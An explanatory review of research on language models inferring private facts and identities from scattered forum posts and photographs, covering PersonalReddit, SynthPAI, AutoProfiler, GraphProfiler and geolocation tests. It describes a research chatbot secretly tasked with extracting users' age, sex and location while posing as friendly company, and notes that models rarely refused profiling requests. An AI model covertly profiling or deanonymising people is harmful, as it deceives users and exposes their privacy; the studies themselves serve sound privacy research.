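# How well language models infer private facts about people from scattered public traces

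## Private facts, public traces and how inference is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can infer facts that people never stated about themselves from ordinary material such as forum comments, product reviews and holiday photographs. One item usually reveals little, but a model that reads many of them together, and knows a great deal about places, jobs and habits of speech, can often infer a person's home city, income bracket, illness or name. Human investigators could always do this for the few people they cared about, but models do it quickly and cheaply for large numbers of people. Since 2023, privacy researchers have been measuring how well models do it.

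A small case shows the mechanism. On Reddit, a site of discussion forums where most people write under made-up names, a commuter grumbles about a "nasty intersection" and the wait there for a "hook turn". Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave this comment to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asked where the writer lived. GPT-4's answer was Melbourne. Its stated reason was that drivers particularly use the hook turn in Melbourne, where someone turning right at certain junctions first pulls over to the left, clear of the trams, and waits for the lights to change. The comment names no city. Melbourne is a best guess and not a proof, but it is a very good guess. (The researchers wrote the comment themselves, so as not to expose anyone, and modelled it on real ones.)

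GPT-4 needed its training data here only for a general fact about traffic in Melbourne, not for anything about the commuter. That separates inference from memorisation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data, and which had been the main privacy worry about language models until then. Memorisation can only expose people whose words were in the training data, but inference works on a comment posted this morning, so scrubbing the training data does not stop it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. It puts attacks that extract training text, or test whether a document was in the training set, under one heading, and the use of models for automated profiling under another.

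Staab and colleagues tested whether models do well on old Reddit posts because the posts were in their training data. They took the 720 longest comments in their collection, cut off the last 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and had the models continue from the opening. Then they went through every close match by hand. They found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, all of which appear in many places online. They could not run the check on Anthropic's models, and it only catches near-verbatim recitation. A model might in principle have absorbed the gist of someone's posts without being able to repeat them. Still, the check makes recall an unlikely explanation for most of what the models got right.

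### Three tasks

Researchers test models on three such tasks, and a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another. Attribute inference means working out a fact that a person did not state, such as their location, income or health. The hook turn is an example, and it does not reveal the commuter's name. Account linking means showing that two accounts belong to the same person, such as a gardening account on Reddit and a political one elsewhere, whether or not anyone learns who that person is. Re-identification, which many papers call deanonymisation, means finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or a redacted text.

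Success at one of these jobs helps with the others. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes re-identification as profiling an anonymous writer from their posts, then matching the profile to a known person. The first step is attribute inference. Linking also helps, because an attacker who knows that one person wrote two anonymous accounts can combine the clues from both. If one of the linked accounts carries a name, the link itself identifies the writer.

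Inferring a private attribute and identifying an anonymous author differ more in their harms than in their methods. When an account already bears its owner's name, the harm comes entirely from inferring the attribute, such as a pregnancy or a debt. Naming the author of an anonymous post that criticises an employer may get the author fired, even if it reveals no new attribute.

### Why a few weak clues are enough

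If each clue halves the world's population of about 8 billion, about one person is left after 33 clues, since 2 to the power of 33 is 8.6 billion. In information theory, each halving is one bit. More generally, a clue shared by a fraction p of people supplies log2(1/p) bits. Sex supplies 1 bit, and a birthday without the year supplies log2(365), or 8.5 bits. Rare facts supply far more. The digital-rights group EFF calculated, using 2007 populations, that living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210 (21,733 residents) supplied 18.2 bits, and that living in 40203, part of Louisville, Kentucky (452 residents), supplied 23.8.

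Now take a writer whose posts suggest a city, an age band and an occupation. The figures here are rounded and partly invented:

- Melbourne has about 5 million of the world's 8 billion people, or one in 1,600. That is 10.6 bits.
- About one person in 16 is between 45 and 49. That is 4 bits.
- Suppose one person in 5,000 teaches physics. That is 12.3 bits.

The total is 26.9 bits, 6 short of the 32.9 that correspond to 8 billion people, so about 60 people still fit the description (5 million divided by 16 and then by 5,000). Adding the writer's sex (1 bit) and a hobby that one person in a hundred has (6.6 bits) lowers the expected number of other people who fit to about 0.3. The writer then has nearly a three-in-four chance of being the only one. Reaching 33 bits does not guarantee a unique match, because about one other person is still expected to fit. Each further bit halves that number.

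Adding up the bits assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that one clue does not change the odds of the next, but they seldom are. The figure of one in 5,000 for physics teachers is a share of everyone, including children, pensioners and people in countries with few secondary schools. Among Melburnians in their late forties, physics teachers might be one in 1,000, in which case the occupation adds 10 bits instead of 12.3 and over 300 people fit the clues instead of 60. In EFF's extreme example, someone's star sign adds nothing once you know their birthday. If you know only that they were born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn still adds 1.6 bits. For each new clue, p should be the share of people who fit it among those who already fit all the earlier ones.

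Dependence between attributes can make people easier or harder to identify. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the example of a Chicago postcode made up mainly of a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65. Being 40 is nearly enough to identify someone there, though it is unremarkable almost anywhere else. By contrast, *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found that a 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and postcode with 3,744 others.

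*33 bits nonsense* (2011), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accepts the arithmetic behind the number 33 but objects to the conclusion some people draw from it, that all information is therefore identifying. The objection has some merit, because a fact narrows the set of candidates only for someone who can find out who else shares it. A person's dislike of a particular intersection carries many bits of identifying information in principle, but it is useless in practice unless another record shows the same person complaining about that intersection under their name.

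### The older attacks, and what they needed

Sweeney, a computer scientist, bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. At the time, US states were distributing hospital records that omitted names but often included postcode, birth date and sex. Anyone who matched the two tables on those three fields could attach diagnoses to named people, as long as the combination was unique. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that it was unique for 87% of Americans.

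That 87% is among the most-cited numbers in privacy research, and it is probably too high. Golle got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap for certain, but guessed that it arose because the 1990 data available by postcode gave ages only in five-year groups. Simple models do give results close to 87%. An article in American Scientist (2014) uses the example of a postcode with 5,000 men and 5,000 women whose birth dates fall at random on 36,500 possible days. On average, 4,360 of each 5,000, or 87%, would share their birth date with nobody of the same sex there. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that the three fields together carry 29.7 bits of information, a little more than the 28 to 29 needed to identify one American. Real people are concentrated in big postcodes and large age cohorts, so fewer of them are unique than these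 calculations suggest.

The precision of the facts matters at least as much as their number. Golle's figure falls from 63% to 0.2% when the year of birth replaces the full date. The share of people who are unique rises again when the area is smaller. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that 44% of Americans are unique on sex and age in years alone within their census block, which is often no more than a few streets.

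Later work extended the idea from demographics to film ratings. In 2006 Netflix, then a film rental service, published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* that a subscriber's ratings can identify their record, even when the attacker has some of the details wrong. Schneier on Security's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007) reports that eight ratings are enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings are false and the dates are up to two weeks off.

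To put names to the records they had singled out, the two researchers turned to IMDb, a film site where people post ratings publicly. They tried a few dozen IMDb users and found strong matches for two, as the newsletter KDnuggets (2007) noted at the time. The demonstration therefore showed that nearly everyone in the data was exposed to an attacker who already knew a little about them, but it left open whether attackers could easily get that knowledge for most subscribers. Looking back in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) saw the main lesson as the limits of making details such as birth dates or postcodes coarser, which gives some protection to a table of demographics but fails for records with hundreds of films, visited places or web pages per person.

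Both attacks relied on structured data, in tables with matching columns, such as birth date in the voter list and the hospital file. Ten years of forum comments have no columns, so somebody had to read them to extract the information. Lermen and colleagues think pseudonymous accounts stayed mostly safe for so long after the Netflix result because an attacker needed either a suitable table or a skilled investigator, and attackers reserved investigators for high-value targets. A language model can read the comments and fill in the table itself.

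### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection that public facts have, even when nobody hides them, because finding and joining them takes too much work. As Paleka, Lermen and colleagues write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". Courts have sometimes treated this protection as worth keeping. In 1989 the US Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record, even though the individual entries were public in courthouses around the country. In its 2014 Google Spain ruling, the European Union's highest court held that people can ask a search engine to drop certain results for their name, even if the pages stay lawfully online. The court reasoned in part that a search on a name assembles an overview of someone's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. Under the mosaic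 theory, a related idea among American judges, many police observations can together amount to a search even if each would be lawful alone. Some judges have applied it to weeks of tracking a car by GPS. These cases all concern aggregation harm, which comes from combining pieces of information that are each harmless alone.

### How researchers score a guess

Every test of these abilities needs ground truth, the correct answer against which researchers score the model's guess. The simplest score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the model's first k guesses. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses in order, so they could report both top-1 and top-3 accuracy. Researchers also have to decide what counts as correct. Staab and colleagues accepted an age within five years of the true one, and they had a separate class for answers that were correct but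 less precise, such as "Ohio" for a person from Cleveland, Ohio. These choices differ between studies and can change a score by several points.

Accuracy doesn't suit re-identification well as a measure, because a wrong name is worse than no name. A wrong name wastes the attacker's effort and may point to an innocent stranger. Researchers therefore usually let the system abstain, or give no answer, when it is not confident enough. They then measure precision, the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly. The table shows invented results for one system on 100 pseudonymous accounts at three levels of caution. All 100 owners are in the candidate pool, the set of profiles the system searches for a match.

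| When the system answers | First guess right | First guess wrong | Abstains | Right within three guesses | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 60 | 40 | 0 | 75 | 60% | 60% |
| When fairly sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 47 | 90% | 45% |
| When nearly certain | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 10% |

In the top row, top-1 accuracy is 60% and top-3 accuracy is 75%. In the middle row, the system makes 50 guesses and gets 45 right, so precision is 45 out of 50 and recall is 45 out of 100. The same system produces every row, and more caution raises its precision but lowers its recall. A fraudster sending thousands of messages might be happy with the top row, but someone about to publish a name would want the bottom one. In a real case, Lermen and colleagues had a model try to find 338 people. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and abstained on 86 of the remaining 87,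 for 90% precision and 67% recall.

Neither score means much unless the reader knows how hard the task was. Random guessing is right half the time with two candidates, but on average only once in 10,000 tries with 10,000 candidates. Precision also drops when many targets have no match.

Accuracy scores for attribute inference can also mislead when one answer is very common. Suppose 80% of a forum's users are men. A program that always answers "male" scores 80%, so a model that scores 85% makes only a quarter fewer errors. If the same model names the right city for 40% of users, and the most common city accounts for only 4% of them, that result is much more impressive despite the lower score. The problem is worst for rare and sensitive attributes. If one user in twenty has a certain illness, always answering "healthy" is 95% accurate but identifies nobody who is ill. Staab and colleagues ran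 this kind of comparison in a side experiment on US census records, where GPT-4 clearly beat a program that always gave the most common answer.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) separates residents into two groups. A statistical model would guess the race and ethnicity of the first group correctly anyway, because they resemble their neighbours. The same guess fails for the second group, who differ from their neighbours and are each the only person of their sex and age group on the block. If such a person's record were deleted, the published tables would contain nothing from which to infer their race and ethnicity, so a correct inference about them has to come from their own data.

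## Tests on written posts with known attributes

To score a model's guesses about people, researchers need posts by writers whose attributes they already know, and few such collections existed in 2023. PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, had collected tweets labelled with the author's gender and sometimes age. Programs learned to predict these attributes from thousands of labelled examples. Staab and colleagues wanted to test many attributes at once, on everyday forum writing, with general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task. They built PersonalReddit to do this, and later tests have reused its attributes, its prompts and much of its scoring.

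### Building PersonalReddit

The researchers started from an archive of more than a billion Reddit comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They kept only comments from 381 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where they expected people to reveal personal information, which left about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users. They drew users from this pool at random and ended up with 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments in total. No profile exceeds about 3,000 tokens, or four and a half pages, because each had to fit into the prompt of every model.

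Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. They did the labelling themselves because the material was sensitive, and they never released it. They gave each label two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard the attribute was to extract.

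At hardness 1, the text states the fact outright. At hardness 2, it takes almost no reasoning. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, for instance, has more or less given their birth year. If the same person says only that they were in first grade at the time, the hardness is 3, because the reader has to know how old first-graders are. At levels 4 and 5 the labellers could use a search engine, though not a language model. One level 4 example discusses fare zones near Stanley Park, which a search places in Vancouver. A level 5 example never names Athens but mentions ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. (Like the hook-turn comment, these examples are invented.)

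The labellers found 1,184 attributes and kept the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" of for scoring. That is about a quarter of the 4,160 facts in question, eight for each of 520 people. PersonalReddit therefore measures how well a model recovers what a careful human reader could also recover. It doesn't score guesses about the other three-quarters, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents an income or a birthplace for someone whose posts contain no clue.

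The researchers then gave the profiles to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They told each model that it was an expert investigator playing a guessing game, and asked it to reason step by step before guessing. The models received only the comments and their dates. The labellers had also seen each comment's subreddit, and had needed it for 51 labels.

### What GPT-4 inferred

GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. Bigger models did better. Llama 2, Meta's open model, scored 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. GPT-4's results varied a lot by attribute:

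| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Sex, location and relationship status account for 676 of the 1,066 labels, and GPT-4 did well on all three. If every attribute counted equally, its average accuracy would be 81%. Location is probably the most impressive result in the table, because the model had to name a place in free text, while for sex it chose between two options. For income it chose from five brackets, and the right one was among its first two guesses 87% of the time. Staab and colleagues noticed that it tended to rank "low income" above "no income".

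The hardness ratings matter more for interpreting the headline number than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 1,184 original labels, 311 (about a quarter) are at level 1, where the writer stated the fact, so they test reading comprehension rather than inference. Another 561 (nearly half) are at level 2, which requires only the easiest kind of inference, such as working out that someone who mentions "my wife" is married.

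GPT-4 was also fairly accurate on the harder cases. Staab and colleagues give exact figures by difficulty level for five of the attributes (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income). Accuracy was 85.0% at level 1, 78.2% at level 2, 77.9% at level 3, 84.2% at level 4 and 69.2% at level 5. They attribute the rise at level 4 to cases that require looking up a fact more than reasoning, since GPT-4 can recall many facts without a search. The mix of attributes may also contribute, because 31 of the 38 level 4 cases are locations. Level 5 has only 13 cases, of which GPT-4 got 9 right, so its figure is very uncertain.

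The labelling took the two researchers a week of eight-hour days, or 112 hours in all, which would have cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. These figures are the source of the much-quoted estimates that GPT-4 is 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than a person. The cost ratio is more meaningful, because the speed ratio mostly depends on how many requests an attacker can run in parallel. GPT-4 ran eight at a time here, and an attacker with a higher usage limit could run more. Both ratios slightly overstate the model's advantage, because the human labellers also had to rate certainty and hardness. The cost gap is still large, at 4 cents a profile against $4.30, and OpenAI cut its prices to a third of their earlier level soon after the paper first came out.

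In the same study, a commercial anonymiser lowered GPT-4's accuracy but left many attributes within reach, and the models rarely refused the request.

### A chatbot that steers the conversation

An attacker who reads old posts is limited to what the target happened to write, but a chatbot can ask the target questions. Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot the public task of being good company and the hidden task of finding out the user's age, sex and place of residence. In each round, the bot wrote private notes on what it had learned and what to find out next, then sent the user a friendly message.

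The researchers thought it unethical to test the bot on real people, so they had GPT-4 play the users as well. Each simulated user had a synthetic profile and an instruction not to reveal the three attributes. One was a 31-year-old software engineer in Zurich. The bot claimed to live in Toronto, mentioned the snow there and asked how the user coped with the cold. The user mentioned alpine peaks, then a driveway under a foot of snow, then Christmas markets with fondue. In the notes to its fifth reply, the bot wrote that it was "almost certain" the user lived in a mountainous part of Europe.

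Over 224 conversations with 20 such users, the bot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). The result for sex is not much better than a coin toss. The result for location is far above chance, but it depends on how talkative the simulated users were, and they were instructed to be specific, include personal details and let their answers "strongly reflect" their profiles. Real people might say less to a stranger, or much more to a chatbot they had come to like. The experiment therefore shows that a 2023 model could carry out the strategy, but it is weak evidence of how often the strategy would work on people.

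### Synthetic people instead of private data

Nobody outside the team could use PersonalReddit, so other researchers could not check the results or test defences on the same posts. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) introduced SynthPAI, a public replacement in which both the people and their comments are artificial.

GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles with the same eight attributes and a description of how each person would write, and the researchers checked the profiles by hand. Each profile served as instructions for an agent, a language model acting as a forum user. A model started each discussion with a post in the style of a popular subreddit, and each agent joined if the topic would interest the person in its profile. Over several rounds, the program took the participating agents in turn and randomly chose whether each would comment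 and which earlier comment it would answer, favouring conversations the agent was already in. The researchers instructed agents to let their profile show strongly without stating any attribute outright, and allowed some to disagree, since language models otherwise tend to agree with everybody.

Yukhymenko and colleagues' dataset contains 7,823 comments in 103 threads. GPT-4 suggested which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a human corrected the suggestions. The researchers then combined the corrected labels into one set per person and kept the 1,110 labels that matched the person's original profile.

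In a test of realism, 40 people judged a mix of synthetic comments from SynthPAI and real Reddit comments. They told them apart 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. They usually answered "human", in 79% of judgments on synthetic comments and 83% of those on real ones. However, half the comments in SynthPAI are shorter than 70 characters, which gives a reader little evidence to judge by. The test doesn't establish that a whole synthetic history would pass for a person's.

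Yukhymenko and colleagues' main argument for the dataset is that it leads to the same conclusions as the real one, PersonalReddit. They ran 18 models on it. GPT-4 again came first, with 76%, closely followed by Claude 3 Opus, and bigger models again beat smaller ones. Scores were about 10 points lower than on PersonalReddit, but the models ranked in the same order. They attribute much of the drop to real people sometimes stating their age, city and salary in one post, which the agents' instructions forbade.

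SynthPAI is a sensible tool for comparing models, but its synthetic people are much simpler than real ones. They have eight attributes and no illnesses, debts, secrets or named children. They leave an average of 26 short comments each, while an active Reddit user leaves hundreds, and they don't change jobs or get divorced between comments. Perhaps the biggest problem is that one language model generated the comments and another inferred the profiles from them. If both learned the same associations from similar training text, a synthetic 45-year-old nurse in Lisbon may be easier to profile than a real one, who may not be typical.

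### AutoProfiler: four agents and no fixed list

The tests so far ask a model for a fixed list of attributes. A blackmailer or stalker would rather know whatever there is to know. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system called AutoProfiler that collects a user's posts and draws up an open-ended profile. Its design copies the division of labour in criminal profiling, with four agents that are language models with different instructions:

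- The Strategist chooses the next action: retrieve, infer, refine or finish.
- The Retriever fetches posts through the platform's official interface, ten at a time.
- The Extractor lists the personal facts it finds in a batch, with up to three possible values for each, the evidence, and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
- The Summarizer merges these into the existing profile and sorts out duplicates and contradictions.

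The loop repeats until no posts are left. Since the system carries forward a compact profile rather than the full text, it could handle users with more than 1,500 comments.

Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, who each wrote an average of 857 posts and comments between January and May 2024. It produced an average of 86 distinct attributes per user. Of all attributes, 19% concerned relationships and 9% concerned health, and the researchers classed another 7% as secrets. The sensitive findings included histories of addiction and experiences as a victim of crime. Fewer than 5% of users had given an explicit identifier such as a name.

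Much of this is gathering facts more than inferring them. In one example, a user who is choosing a car says that a small two-seater wouldn't suit someone of 6'5''. Elsewhere, the same user consoles a stranger by mentioning that they lost their own father early. Neither fact had to be deduced, but few people would read 857 comments to find them, and a profile that lists both reveals far more about the person than either comment did in its thread.

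To test the profiles' accuracy, two of the researchers checked 1,000 attributes and counted an attribute as correct only if both agreed. All the attributes that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 for confidence passed, and those make up 98% of the total. This perfect score is hard to accept as a measure of accuracy, because the two researchers had no other information about these users. They could tell whether the posts supported an attribute but not whether it was true. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data has no ground truth.

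The Twitter test of AutoProfiler had more reliable ground truth because its subjects, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, posted under their own names. Names, places and organisations in the tweets were masked, and AutoProfiler's inferences were compared with each person's homepage and professional profiles. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler inferred 88% of the attributes correctly for the researchers and 90% for the students. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the figures were 90% and 91%. This is good evidence for the kinds of facts academics put on a homepage, which rarely include health or marital problems.

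One of their findings about Reddit is unsupported. They report a clear inverse relationship between how sensitive a user's disclosures are and how identifying they are, and conclude that people who share intimate things avoid identifying themselves. But they scored each type of attribute by hand for sensitivity and identifiability, both from 1 to 10, and the two sets of scores are nearly opposite. Secrets get 10 for sensitivity and 1 for identifiability, health gets 9 and 2, and explicit identifiers get 1 and 10. Averages of those scores would show an inverse relationship regardless of how people behaved.

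They also searched LinkedIn by hand for people who matched the ten most identifying user profiles, and found between one and five candidates for each. Only one user had a single candidate. That candidate's age and language also matched, which makes the identification plausible but does not confirm it.

### Newer models, and whether the agents help

Du and colleagues compared models on SynthPAI using both AutoProfiler and the simple method from 2023, which puts all of a person's comments in one prompt. The table gives the percentage of attributes inferred correctly.

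| Attribute | One prompt, GPT-4 | One prompt, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-4 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 88.0 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 79.2 | 81.5 | 89.6 | 92.5 |
| Location | 80.0 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
| Age | 69.4 | 71.9 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 73.9 | 78.2 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| Education | 73.0 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
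| Income | 66.7 | 68.4 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

With one prompt, GPT-5 scores between 0.4 and 4.5 points higher than GPT-4, a small gain given that it is far stronger at most other tasks. One explanation is that GPT-4 had already picked up most of the clues in these short comments, and even a stronger model can't infer someone's income from text that contains no clues to it. GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, but if this explanation is right, newer models won't score much higher on SynthPAI, and the benchmark will be of little further use for measuring progress.

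The apparent gain from AutoProfiler is much larger, at more than 20 points for occupation with GPT-4, but it disappears in a later comparison. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, reran both methods with GPT-4o and scored all the answers by one rule. The single prompt got 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. The rule is generous, accepting the right country when the label is a city, which probably explains some of the rise in the single prompt's score. Du and colleagues may also have compared new scores for AutoProfiler with old scores for the single prompt, because their single-prompt figures for GPT-4 are identical to those Yukhymenko and colleagues published in 2024.

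AutoProfiler did worse than the single prompt on real posts with long histories, where its agents ought to help most. Khan and colleagues tested both on 208 users from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories, with 93,591 comments in total. AutoProfiler completed only 144 of the users. On the users that every method completed, it got 82.2% of ages and sexes right, against 94.8% for the single prompt. Khan and colleagues built a competing system, so their rerun may not show AutoProfiler at its best. Even so, the attack doesn't seem to need elaborate engineering. A capable model and one paragraph of instructions are enough to achieve most of the accuracy, at least for a fixed list of attributes.

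### Tracing an inference to its posts

GraphProfiler, Khan and colleagues' own system, is slightly less accurate than the single prompt (86.7% on SynthPAI) but reports which posts it based each guess on. It stores each post as a separate file, and a model extracts people, places, jobs, habits and the links between them. These form a network in which each item is linked to the post it came from. To infer income, for example, the system retrieves the parts of the network related to money, makes a guess and cites the items it used.

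GraphProfiler inferred that a synthetic user had a low income by combining scattered remarks about part-time work, budgeting and student life, although the user never mentioned being poor. The guess changed to a medium income when the researchers deleted the posts GraphProfiler had cited, but stayed low when they instead deleted the same number of random posts.

On PANDORA, the system typically cited about 3% of a user's comments. Given only the cited comments, a model got the attribute right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random ones. The cited comments are therefore informative, but they often don't contain all the evidence. For 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, it still inferred 73.3% of the attributes correctly after every cited comment was deleted, compared with 88.3% after random comments were deleted. The drop after random deletions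 suggests that some of the original answers were unstable. Deleting the cited comments also often fails to hide an attribute because people with long histories reveal it in many other comments.

### Whether the labels are true

The "correct" answers in PersonalReddit are what human labellers inferred from the same comments the model saw. To test whether these labels were good enough, Staab and colleagues had both labellers work on about a quarter of the data. Where both felt reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. Only 7 of the 24 disagreements were serious, and the rest were cases like Boston versus Massachusetts. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels, which suggests that some of its apparent errors elsewhere were due to doubtful labels.

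However, two readers can agree and both be wrong. If a teenager poses as a lawyer convincingly enough, both labellers and GPT-4 will answer "lawyer", and the model's wrong answer will be scored as correct. SynthPAI gives some idea of how often readers are wrong, because its profiles contain the true answers. The human labels matched them 83% of the time. Readers of real posts may do better or worse, but an error rate of one in six would be large compared with the differences between models that these papers report. Yukhymenko and colleagues then removed the labels that didn't match. This makes SynthPAI's remaining labels true, but it also removes the people whose comments misled a human reader and might also mislead a model.

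Models still do well where better labels exist. Staab and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 1,900 English-language Twitter accounts from PAN, half men's and half women's, and it got the gender right for 90.2%. The best program in the 2018 competition, trained on 3,000 labelled accounts, got 82.2% on a comparable set. PANDORA's labels come from the tags that users attach to their own names, and Khan and colleagues removed comments that directly stated age or sex before getting their 94.8%. These results make it very unlikely that the 2023 findings are an artefact of the labelling, but they cover only age and sex, which are among the easier attributes. RedDust, which *SPARC* (2026) describes in a survey of the available data, also has labels for profession, hobbies and family status, for over 300,000 Reddit users. These labels come from the users' own statements, so RedDust covers only people willing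 to disclose such facts. Later studies asked the people profiled.

The choice of subreddits is harder to defend. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forums whose comments come largely from people with a given attribute, then pruned its suggestions by hand. The final list includes forums for Houston, student nurses, divorced men and women over 30. People posting there will reveal more about themselves than people discussing chess. Du and colleagues used a similar list of 438 forums and picked the 250 most active users. They defend this by arguing that privacy is about the worst case, and that an attack succeeds if it exposes even a small group. That is a fair argument that the danger exists, but neither study supports an estimate of what share of Reddit users are exposed.

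Models also guess from stereotype. In its private notes during the Zurich conversation, the chatbot treated shovelling snow off a driveway as a hint that the user was male, and later did the same with the word "mate". The guess was right. Such guesses usually are, so overall accuracy doesn't expose the habit. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for a woman who shovels her own driveway. The labellers may have shared the stereotype, in which case they would also label her male and the model's wrong guess would be scored as correct. None of these studies reports accuracy separately for people who are unusual for their group.

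Staab and colleagues do not report how well a fixed guess would do on PersonalReddit, but *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that always guessing the median age came within five years for 24.0% of authors in SynthPAI. GPT-4's 69.4% covers only authors whose comments hold a clue to their age, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to be explained by guessing a common age.

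Evidence is scarcest for the attributes people might most want to hide. GPT-4 inferred income correctly in 25 of 40 cases (62.5%), and with so few cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%. Neither PersonalReddit nor SynthPAI covers health. AutoProfiler inferred many health conditions, but nobody knows how many of them the users actually had.

Memorisation may also affect newer models' scores. Staab and colleagues checked for memorised comments only in models from 2023. Du and colleagues used posts from 2024 to avoid the problem, but warn that GPT-5 may have seen those in training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could sometimes name the Reddit user behind a single comment, with no web search and no list of candidates. A model that recognises the writer may already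 know where they live, so its score on old Reddit posts could reflect recognition as well as inference. A search for word-for-word copying would not detect this.

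## Tests on photographs

The commuter in the hook-turn example revealed that they were in Melbourne by mentioning one traffic rule. A photo of the same junction would also show tram wires, number plates, shop signs and street trees, whether or not the photographer noticed them. Phones often save GPS coordinates in the photo file, but researchers remove these before a test so that the model can use only the picture.

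### How a model locates a photo

Vision-language models turn a picture into tokens and process them together with the words of the prompt. They can therefore apply the same general knowledge that connects hook turns with Melbourne to anything they recognise in a photo. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted the clues that three models cited in 596 answers naming the right metropolitan area. The most common kinds included architecture, vegetation, lighting, number plates, street signs and rubbish-collection equipment. On a smaller set of pictures from around the US, OpenAI's o3 most often cited street layout and front-garden design.

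Road markings, utility poles and the language of signs in a photograph can narrow the location to one country or a few. Plants and building styles suggest a region, and a number plate may show the state. To identify the street, a model usually needs a rarer clue, such as a shop name, a street sign or an unusual building.

Models can list clues that had little effect on their answer, so covering part of the picture is a better test of which clues matter. Luo and colleagues gave o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, with a stainless-steel cross, and it correctly named the church. With the cross covered, o3 could name only the city, which it worked out from the skyline and the broad stretch of water. In another photo with several good clues, covering one made no difference. The researchers give only a few such examples and don't count how often each result occurred.

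Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, measured how much clues in photographs help models, but only for written text. They covered up the most important text in 120 pictures of Korean shopping and leisure areas. This reduced the number of pictures located to within 1 km from 28 to 21 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 20 to 19 for o3. The text helped, but both models located at least three-quarters as many pictures without it.

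Zooming in helps because models often receive large pictures at reduced resolution, which makes small print unreadable. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) let OpenAI's GPT-4V choose three parts of a picture to enlarge, then sent it the enlarged pieces. In one kitchen photo, the model could see a document but not read it. Enlarging the document showed that it was a Colorado tax form. Zooming raised the share of precise locations the model got right from 59.2% to 65.8%, about five more photos in a set of fewer than 80.

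Web search lets a model look up a shop name or check whether a guess fits. Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 Google Street View pictures with and without its tools, which include search and zoom. It placed 17 pictures within 564 metres of the correct location with tools, compared with 8 without. The median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km when it used tools.

Search is less useful when a picture contains nothing to look up. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models pick the right country from four options for 500 panoramas, after removing easy cases such as those with visible flags. Search lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and by 13.2 points for GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o identified the country from the trees and fencing without search, but overlooked both when it could search. On pictures with more detail, where the task was to find the street or town,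 search raised the average score slightly.

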